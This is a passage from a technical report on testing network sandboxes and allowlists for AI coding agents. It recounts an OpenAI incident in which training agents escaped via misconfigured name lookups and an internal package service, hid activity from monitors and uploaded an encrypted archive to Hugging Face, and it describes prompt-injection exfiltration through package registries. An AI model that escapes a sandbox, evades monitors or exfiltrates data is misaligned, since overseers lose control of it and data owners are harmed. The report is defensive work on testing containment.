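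Later events show how difficult this is. OpenAI removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models, but on September 20 a model got out through misconfigured name lookups. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its testing agents later found no internet route that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This is a narrower claim than saying no route existed, and it is consistent with the finding that most of the remaining services gave limited access.

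An operator can go further by stocking the service with the packages the work requires and then removing its internet connection. Similarly, OpenAI's models now train on indexed and cached web pages instead of live sites, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. An offline package service would over-block whenever an agent needed a package that nobody had stored, so this approach suits a fixed benchmark better than everyday coding.

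Monitoring the package service can prompt someone to cut either link, but it doesn't cut them by itself. GitLab describes normal traffic to such a service as monotonous, with short connections and small downloads that mostly succeed. It suggests alerts for long connections, bulk outbound data, repeated requests for missing packages and any use of administration functions.

There was plenty of unusual activity to notice in this case. METR initially inspected the storage area that held the main message board and contained about 20 million entries. Leaving aside the messages, it judged that fewer than 5% of the entries looked like ordinary use of the service.

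OpenAI struggled partly with responding to what people had already seen. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also found cases of forbidden internet access. In June, the staff who investigated the scanning alert traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a route through the network, but they advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Under OpenAI's new rules for the most severe alerts, responders have to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

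OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim comes from a retrospective test, run after OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its monitors. GitLab's proposed signals could flag normal activity. Agents often try several sources when a package is missing, as they did in *Permission Denied*, so a run of failed requests may be normal for them. An operator would have to measure ordinary agent traffic before choosing a threshold.

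**Treating the service as exposed to the internet.** If an untrusted program can contact an internal service, GitLab advises securing that service as though anyone on the internet could contact it. This means prompt updates, strong authentication and few privileges. These measures leave both links in place but make it harder for an agent to take over the service between them.

Events since July support this advice. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cited reports that attackers were exploiting another flaw in the same package service. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) also tells operators to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access. JFrog emphasizes fast patching most, but vendors and operators can't patch a flaw they don't know about. OpenAI had reported the June flaw to JFrog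 by July 6, but agents still got out two days later through another one.

GitLab's post reports no experiment with any of the four measures, and OpenAI introduced many changes together, so the published evidence can't show how much each measure would have contributed. An operator who has time for only one should probably start by limiting the service's own egress, since that doesn't depend on predicting the next flaw or on someone responding to an alert.

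### When an allowed service accepts uploads

Data can also leave through an allowed service that is working as intended. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the npm registry as an example. Agents need it to install packages, but anyone with a free account can also publish packages there. An attacker who controls an agent through prompt injection may be able to make it publish private data to the registry, where the attacker can read it. Code hosts, online documents and cloud storage carry the same risk.

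In these cases the attacker only needs the service to store data from the agent and let the attacker retrieve it. The attacker doesn't have to take over the service or use its connection to other hosts. PromptArmor therefore recommends asking whether an outsider could supply the account or location to which the agent sends data. Knowing that a reputable company owns the domain doesn't answer this question, because many of the company's customers are strangers to the operator.

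Allowing only exact host names helps with cloud storage when each customer has its own host name, but not with a registry where everyone publishes through the same host. The operator of an agent that needs such a registry can use a proxy that permits downloads and refuses uploads, or an internal package service that agents can only read from.

An internal package service keeps agents from uploading directly to a public registry, but it can give them indirect access to anything the service can contact. OpenAI's agents couldn't contact a public registry directly, yet they ended up with access to the whole internet. An operator who adds such a service should therefore limit what it can contact from the start. The operator should also test whether "read-only" access actually prevents writing, because OpenAI's agents managed to leave messages with permissions meant for installing packages.

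### Inspecting content as well as destinations

These cases support inspecting the content of requests, because a list of host names can't distinguish a package download from an upload of stolen passwords if both go to the same registry. A system that reads the request can block the upload and allow the download, whereas a narrower allowlist would remove a host that the task needs. Even a rule against uploads would be too broad for a service like GitHub, where an agent may need to send code as part of its job, so inspecting content may be the operator's only way to separate permitted data from secrets.

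Inspecting traffic usually requires decrypting it, which breaks some programs and lets the proxy read prompts, source code and credentials. An operator who wants to prevent leaks may be reluctant to gather all that data in one place.

Inspection also makes errors, and small error rates matter when agents send many requests. Suppose that a company's agents send 100,000 requests in a day, of which 10 contain stolen data. An inspection system catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

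| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Containing stolen data | 10 | 9 |
| Legitimate | 99,990 | about 500 |

Fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are harmful. If the system blocks every flagged request, it interrupts about 500 legitimate ones. If it only raises alerts, someone has to find the 9 real cases among them, and one theft still goes unnoticed. These rates are invented and a real system's may differ, so any operator considering inspection needs to measure both false alarms and missed thefts on its own traffic.

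A capable agent can also make data unreadable before sending it. During the July intrusion, agents encrypted a private 16 MB archive, split it into parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face. A filter that searches for recognisable secrets would probably have missed them, but one that checks for large uploads or unreadable contents might have flagged them. Measuring size doesn't require decryption, and OpenAI now checks approved connections for unusual volumes of data as well as for signs of theft.

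Much of this advice comes from companies with a commercial interest in it. AWS sells a firewall that can decrypt and inspect traffic, GitLab sells a development and security platform, and JFrog sells the package service at the centre of the incident. PromptArmor is a security company. OpenAI recommends testing defences with AI agents and offers its own cyber-capable models to defenders. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but an operator should ask for error rates from independent tests before paying for inspection.

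Inspection is most attractive where the operator already runs the receiving service. A package service has to read each request to answer it, so checking those requests doesn't expose data that the operator couldn't already see. The check can also be narrow, because a legitimate request should contain little more than a package name and version. The check should run in a separate program in front of the service, so that an agent that takes over the service can't turn it off.

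## GitLab's sandbox test: what shows that a policy works

OpenAI had tested its sandbox before agents got out of it, so passing a test is reassuring only about what the test covered. GitLab has published a test for the sandbox around its remote flows. Each run prints evidence of what the sandbox permits. The test is a useful model for testing other policies, partly because GitLab also explains what the test can't check.

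### Fourteen checks

The test, called Sandbox Probe, is itself a remote flow. A user starts it by mentioning it in a comment on an issue, and an agent runs two scripts and posts their output there. The agent doesn't choose the checks or interpret the results. One script lists the expected and actual result of each check, and the other gives the raw output of the commands so a reader can verify those results.

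The test has 14 checks. Some compare the intended rules with the runner's settings, and others try to write files in permitted and protected places. The agent's process has full administrator rights in GitLab's default image, so ordinary file permissions can't explain a blocked write, and the sandbox is the likely cause.

The network checks request five domains through the sandbox's proxy, each in three ways. The project's file turns on GitLab's recommended list, allows example.com and denies pypi.org. On October 16, 2026, GitLab ran the test in both flexible mode, in which projects can add hosts, and strict mode, in which they can't:

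| Domain | Flexible mode | Strict mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| gitlab.com | Permitted | Permitted | Always allowed |
| registry.npmjs.org | Permitted | Permitted | Recommended list |
| pypi.org | Refused | Refused | Project's deny-list |
| example.com | Permitted | Refused | Project's allowlist, which strict mode ignores |
| httpbin.org | Refused | Refused | On no list |

All 14 checks gave the expected results in both modes. They did so again when GitLab repeated the flexible-mode run on November 17 with a newer version of the test.

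The sandbox blocked pypi.org, which has a deny entry but is also on the recommended list. This is good evidence that a deny entry overrides an allow entry in this sandbox. The refusal message doesn't prove it, since the proxy returns "blocked-by-allowlist" for every blocked domain. But the same run permitted registry.npmjs.org, so the recommended list was in force and the deny entry is the likely cause. An operator could confirm this by deleting the deny entry and checking that pypi.org becomes reachable.

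GitLab's post also shows that the proxy checks the always-allowed destinations before the deny-list, so a deny entry for gitlab.com should have no effect. GitLab's documentation doesn't confirm this, and the test didn't include such an entry.

Operators can replace the five domains with their own and mark each as expected to pass or be blocked. In strict mode, a project can't turn on the recommended list itself, so registry.npmjs.org will be blocked unless the group's owner has turned the list on. Switching modes affects every project in the group that uses the agent platform, so GitLab advises people to compare the modes in a group they own and restore the original setting afterwards.

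The test has several gaps. Traffic to private network addresses doesn't go through the proxy, so the test doesn't cover it. A company's own package service usually has such an address, and OpenAI's agents got out through that kind of service. The test also can't check the rule that protects SSH keys, because the default image has no folder for them. Even when every check passes, GitLab tokens remain available inside the sandbox, so an agent could still send them to a permitted host that accepts uploads.

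Sandbox Probe uses the default image and has no setup script, so all its checks run inside the sandbox. In a project with a setup script, the script runs before the sandbox starts and can read all the flow's variables, including the access token of the person who triggered the flow. A clean report therefore doesn't cover what a setup script can reach.

### When the sandbox doesn't start

GitLab's sandbox needs Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime in the job's image. The job must also be able to create namespaces, the Linux feature that gives a process its own restricted view of the machine. If the runtime is missing or can't create the sandbox, the flow runs without it by default. It can then contact anything the runner can, and neither the allowlist nor the deny-list applies.

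GitLab notes that a flow "can run fine and still be unprotected." A warning appears in the job log, but people have little reason to read the log of a job that succeeded.

The fallback lets jobs keep running when someone changes an image or a runner. That may be acceptable for a job with no credentials and no private code. It is the wrong default for most agent jobs, because the operator quickly notices a failed job but may never notice an unprotected one.

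GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail instead. The owner of a top-level group or the administrator of an installation can turn it on for all projects under them, and projects can't turn it off in their configuration files. Claude Code's equivalent is `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`. Both settings are off by default.

GitLab documents that its setting can't guarantee isolation for projects with their own image or a setup script. The check only looks for a command called `srt`, the runtime's program, and the image or script could put a different program under that name. GitLab advises requiring a security reviewer's approval for changes to the configuration file, and warns that such changes affect more people than the person who commits them.

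Unlike approval, a firewall on the runner's host doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing the problem. GitLab recommends one for jobs that may run without the sandbox. On Kubernetes, a network policy for the job can serve the same purpose. Both operate outside the job, so they remain in place when the sandbox is missing.

An operator can test the setting by turning it on and running a job with an image that lacks the runtime, so the sandbox can't start. The job should stop with an error. The operator should repeat the test on each kind of runner in use, since some hosts don't let jobs create namespaces even in privileged mode, where jobs have extra rights on the machine.

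Sandbox Probe can also detect a missing sandbox. The first line of its report reads ACTIVE if the sandbox's settings exist and a write outside the permitted folders failed. If it reads NOT ACTIVE, the flow probably ran unprotected, and the other results don't describe the sandbox.

### An empty allowlist that blocked nothing

A sandbox can start normally and still leave the network open. Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime did this when its allowlist was empty. Under default deny, an empty allowlist should block every host, which is also the behavior described in the runtime's documentation.

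GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2025-66479* (December 4, 2025) describes a bug that kept the runtime from properly enforcing the network sandbox if the policy had no allowed domains. Code in the sandbox could then make outside requests, although operators had assumed the runtime would block all outbound traffic. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 0.0.16; all earlier versions were affected.

CIRCL's *GHSA-9GQJ-5W7C-VX47* (2025), a copy of GitHub's advisory kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, rates the severity as low. The rating assumes that the attacker already has high privileges on the machine. It probably understates the risk for coding agents, because an attacker can use prompt injection to make an agent run commands without having an account on the machine. The bug also affected operators who had asked for the strictest policy.

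One request from inside the sandbox would have revealed the bug. A tester first checks that the machine can reach a public host from outside the sandbox, then tries to reach the same host from inside it with the allowlist empty. The request should fail, but in the affected versions it could succeed. The bug appeared only when the allowlist was empty, so tests with any entries in the list would have missed it. Operators therefore need to test the exact policy they plan to use.

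The ACTIVE line in GitLab's report alone wouldn't catch a bug like this, because it depends on the settings and a blocked file write, but the request to httpbin.org tests the network. GitLab's flows were probably safe from this bug, since their allowlist always contains a few fixed destinations. GitLab now requires custom images to use version 0.0.20 or later of the runtime.

An empty list can also permit everything by design. In Blaxel's sandboxes, an empty `allowedDomains` setting allows every host that isn't on the deny-list. In Anthropic's runtime, an empty setting of the same name blocks every host, so an operator who copies an empty list from one product to the other needs to repeat the one-request test.

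### Four questions

An evaluation of a combined policy should answer four questions:

1. Is the policy in force?
2. Does each request get the predicted decision?
3. Do tasks still succeed?
4. Does unwanted traffic stop when an agent actively looks for a route?

Sandbox Probe helps with the first two. The others require ordinary tasks and an agent that tries to get data out.

As with Copilot's firewall, the operator has to test each kind of process to find out whether the policy is in force. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) still run directly on the host when only the Bash tool is sandboxed, so the operator has to test them too. Anthropic's other isolation methods put the whole Claude Code process inside the boundary. Anthropic also says its runtime can wrap an MCP server, which would then need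 its own test.

For the predicted decisions, the operator should write down the expected results before running anything. Otherwise, it is easy to find a reason why a surprising result was right. Such a test can be small. Collabnix's *Network Enforcement Demo*, a workshop on Docker's sandboxes, uses three requests to check an allow rule, a deny rule and default deny.

### Hosts to probe

Three requests can show that there is a fault without showing which list caused it. The table gives the expected result for four hosts with each list on and off. The operator has copied a Datadog host from a vendor's documentation into allowlist A and also added it to telemetry deny-list T. The last host is a server that the tester controls.

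| Host | Role | In A | In T | No list | A only | T only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| registry.npmjs.org | Needed | yes | no | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| http-intake.logs.datadoghq.com | Telemetry | yes | yes | Permitted | Permitted | Refused | Refused |
| api.anthropic.com | Both | yes | no | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| control.example | Neither | no | no | Permitted | Refused | Permitted | Refused |

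Suppose both lists should apply. If the Datadog host is reachable but the control host isn't, then T is missing or an allow entry overrides it. If the control host is reachable but the Datadog host isn't, default deny isn't working. If both are reachable, the policy may not be in force at all. The npm registry has to stay reachable throughout. Otherwise, a broken network connection could look like a strict policy.

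The operator has left api.anthropic.com out of T to keep model calls working, so the result for that host is the same under every condition. This test can't show whether telemetry still goes there.

The tester should observe these results from outside the sandbox because, as with AWS's firewall, an error or apparent connection inside it isn't reliable evidence of what the policy did. For the control host, the tester can put a different random string in each request and search the server's log for it. For the other hosts, a firewall or traffic recorder beyond the last filter can show whether any traffic got out. The tester should also check the name resolver's log, because a lookup can leave the environment even if the connection that follows doesn't.

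Some products permit destinations that appear on neither list. When an E2B allowlist contains a domain name, the sandbox can also contact 8.8.8.8, Google's public name resolver. E2B permits all traffic to that address, not only name lookups, and a deny entry doesn't block it. Predictions based only on A and T would miss this, so the tester should also probe any such exceptions that the product's documentation describes. Operators can choose other resolvers or none, but E2B permits all traffic to any they choose.

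### Comparing four conditions

The same four conditions can show how each list affects ordinary work. The agent attempts the same tasks with no list, with only the allowlist, with only the deny-list, and with both. Everything else should stay the same, including the model, the starting files and the time limit.

Task success is the share of runs in which the agent completes the work properly. GitLab's *How to design a decision-grade pilot for agentic AI* recommends judging the whole workflow, including whether the agent stayed within its authority and how much human effort it needed. By that standard, a run fails if the agent gets a package from a source its instructions prohibit, even if the tests pass.

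Over-blocking is the share of needed hosts that the policy refuses. Excess reach is the number of unneeded hosts from a fixed test set that the policy permits. It is harder to express as a share because nobody can test every host on the internet. The deny-list's added effect is the difference in each measure between using the allowlist alone and using both lists.

The numbers in this example are invented. The tester runs each of 40 tasks five times under each condition and probes 50 hosts, 20 of which the tasks need. The allowlist A contains 18 of the needed hosts and 7 that the tasks don't need. The deny-list T contains 8 telemetry hosts, 3 of which are also in A. T also contains one needed host that someone added by mistake, and this host is in A too.

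| Condition | Successful runs (of 200) | Needed hosts refused (of 20) | Unneeded hosts permitted (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 180 | 0 | 30 |
| Allowlist only | 174 | 2 | 7 |
| Deny-list only | 176 | 1 | 22 |
| Both | 170 | 3 | 4 |

Without any list, 20 runs fail, so the lists can't have caused all 30 failures in the last row. Over-blocking is 10% with the allowlist alone and 15% with both lists. The deny-list blocks 8 unneeded hosts on its own but only 3 more when added to the allowlist, which already blocks the other 5. A vendor that tested its deny-list without an allowlist would therefore overstate how much it adds for an operator who already has an allowlist.

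Four fewer runs succeeded with the deny-list, a drop of two percentage points, but that difference could easily be chance. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about −5 to +9 points. Reliably detecting a true drop of two points would take roughly 4,700 runs per condition. The host probes are more informative at this scale because they identify the needed host that T blocks. The operator can then delete that entry and recheck the affected tasks, which takes much less work than thousands of runs.

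Probing a telemetry host shows whether the policy permits connections to it, but the software may never send anything there. The tester should therefore also count the telemetry connections that get out during the tasks. If there are none under the allowlist alone, perhaps because the vendor's opt-out works, T is only a backup. Blocking one host at a time, as in the tests on household devices, shows which hosts the tasks need but not what each list contributes, so it can't replace this comparison.

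No published test of this kind seems to exist for AI agents. GitLab's probe comes closest to testing a combined policy, but the host it denies is a package registry, not a telemetry host, and the flow performs no ordinary tasks. Davidovich and colleagues ran ordinary tasks under an allowlist but didn't measure its security benefit. We therefore don't yet know how much a telemetry deny-list adds to a documentation-based allowlist in practice.

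### An agent that looks for a way out

A fixed set of requests can't show what happens when an agent keeps trying. To find out, the tester can put a made-up secret in the agent's files and instruct the agent to deliver it to a server the tester controls. The attempt succeeds if the secret arrives by any route. The tester can repeat the experiment with the instruction hidden in a web page, which also tests whether the agent follows the hidden instruction.

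In the test, the agent needs the same tools and freedom that it will have at work. Similarly, according to GitLab's guide to pilots, a team learns little about how safely an agent would carry out actions if it only recommends them. An agent that has to ask before each command would probably make fewer attempts, so a clean result would be weak evidence of how an agent would behave when running unattended overnight.

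claude-sandbox's *Verification checks*, from an open-source project for isolating Claude Code, describes a test in two phases. The first consists of 18 fixed checks. If all of them pass, the second makes 10 attempts to break out. Any failure makes the whole command fail, so a team can add it to an automated build and stop the build when the sandbox no longer works.

The order also makes the test safer, because testers can avoid telling an agent to escape from a sandbox that has already failed a simple check. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their* (2026) mentions three incidents in which Claude models in outside evaluation environments reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Testers should therefore run the escape attempts in a closed network, with their own servers standing in for the internet.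 This is essential for the condition with no list, because nothing else would contain the agent.

The closed network should include copies of the services that the agent may use. InfoQ counts these services as part of what an agent can attack. Replacing the package service with a folder of files would remove from the test the kind of route that OpenAI's agents used. The tester also has to record what each service contacts.

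Some routes out of the sandbox work only after the agent has finished. InfoQ describes attacks in which coding agents changed files that trusted programs outside the sandbox later used. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this a "trust handoff" flaw. If the tester stops recording when the agent exits, the recording won't show a secret that leaves during the next build. The recording should continue until the programs that normally use the agent's files have run.

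These runs can also test the monitoring. InfoQ suggests watching for repeated failures followed by alternative approaches, and for attempts to access credentials. The tester knows when each attempt happened, so they can check whether it raised an alert and how long someone took to respond. Alerts raised during the ordinary tasks from the four-condition comparison count as false alarms.

### What 300 clean runs show

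Suppose the agent makes 300 attempts, each a separate run, and the secret never arrives. The escape rate could still be above zero. If each run has the same chance p of an escape and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The chance of a test with no escapes falls to 5% when the true escape rate, p, is about 1%. If p were higher, more than 95% of such tests would have at least one escape, so 1% is called the 95% upper bound. For larger tests without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound as the exact calculation.

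| Independent runs without an escape | 95% upper bound on the escape rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% bound on the escape rate per run may be too weak for a system that runs often, because at that rate the chance of at least one escape in 100 independent runs is about 63%.

The runs may also be less independent than they appear. If the 300 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times, and all ten repetitions of each scenario turn out the same way, the test contains only 30 independent results and the bound is 9.5%. Repeating GitLab's five requests 300 times would provide even less evidence, because a working proxy should respond the same way every time. This might reveal an unreliable proxy, but it wouldn't test any new hosts or routes.

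The bound applies only to runs like those in the test. A stronger model might find a route that the tested model missed, and an attacker can keep changing a malicious page until it works. A software update or a new entry in A also changes the system. After any such change, the operator should at least rerun the fixed probes and some of the escape attempts.

If one of the 300 runs leads to an escape, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, but the escape route matters more than the bound. The operator should close that route and start a new series of runs. Dropping the failed run and counting the other 299 as clean would be misleading, because they tested the old policy.

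### When two layers miss the same attempts

Testing each layer separately isn't enough to show how well they work together. Suppose a sandbox's proxy misses 10% of escape attempts and the runner's firewall misses 20%. If the misses are independent, both layers miss 2%, because 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. If the firewall misses every attempt that the proxy misses, the joint rate is 10%. The general formula is:

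P(both miss) = P(proxy misses) × P(firewall misses, given that the proxy missed)

The last term is 20% if the failures are independent and 100% if they coincide as much as possible. It is zero in the best case, where the firewall stops everything that gets past the proxy.

A single shared gap can account for most of the joint rate. In an invented test of 1,000 attempts, 80 use a package service that both layers permit. The proxy also misses 20 of the other 920 attempts, and the firewall misses 120 of them:

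| Attempts | Number | Proxy misses | Firewall misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the permitted service | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| By other routes, with independent misses | 920 | 20 | 120 | about 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | about 83 |

The separate miss rates are still 10% and 20%, but the joint rate is about 8%, four times the 2% you get by multiplying them. Improving how the firewall treats other routes would hardly change the joint rate. Limiting what the package service can contact might prevent most of the 83 escapes.

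To measure the joint rate, the tester has to test each layer on the same attempts. In normal use, only requests that the proxy allows reach the firewall, so the firewall's log doesn't give its miss rate for all attempts. The tester can run the attempts with only the proxy on, then with only the firewall, and then with both. Replaying a recorded set of requests compares the layers more cleanly, because a live agent may change its approach depending on which layer blocks it. Runs with a live agent and both layers on are still necessary, because they include routes that the agent finds only after being blocked.
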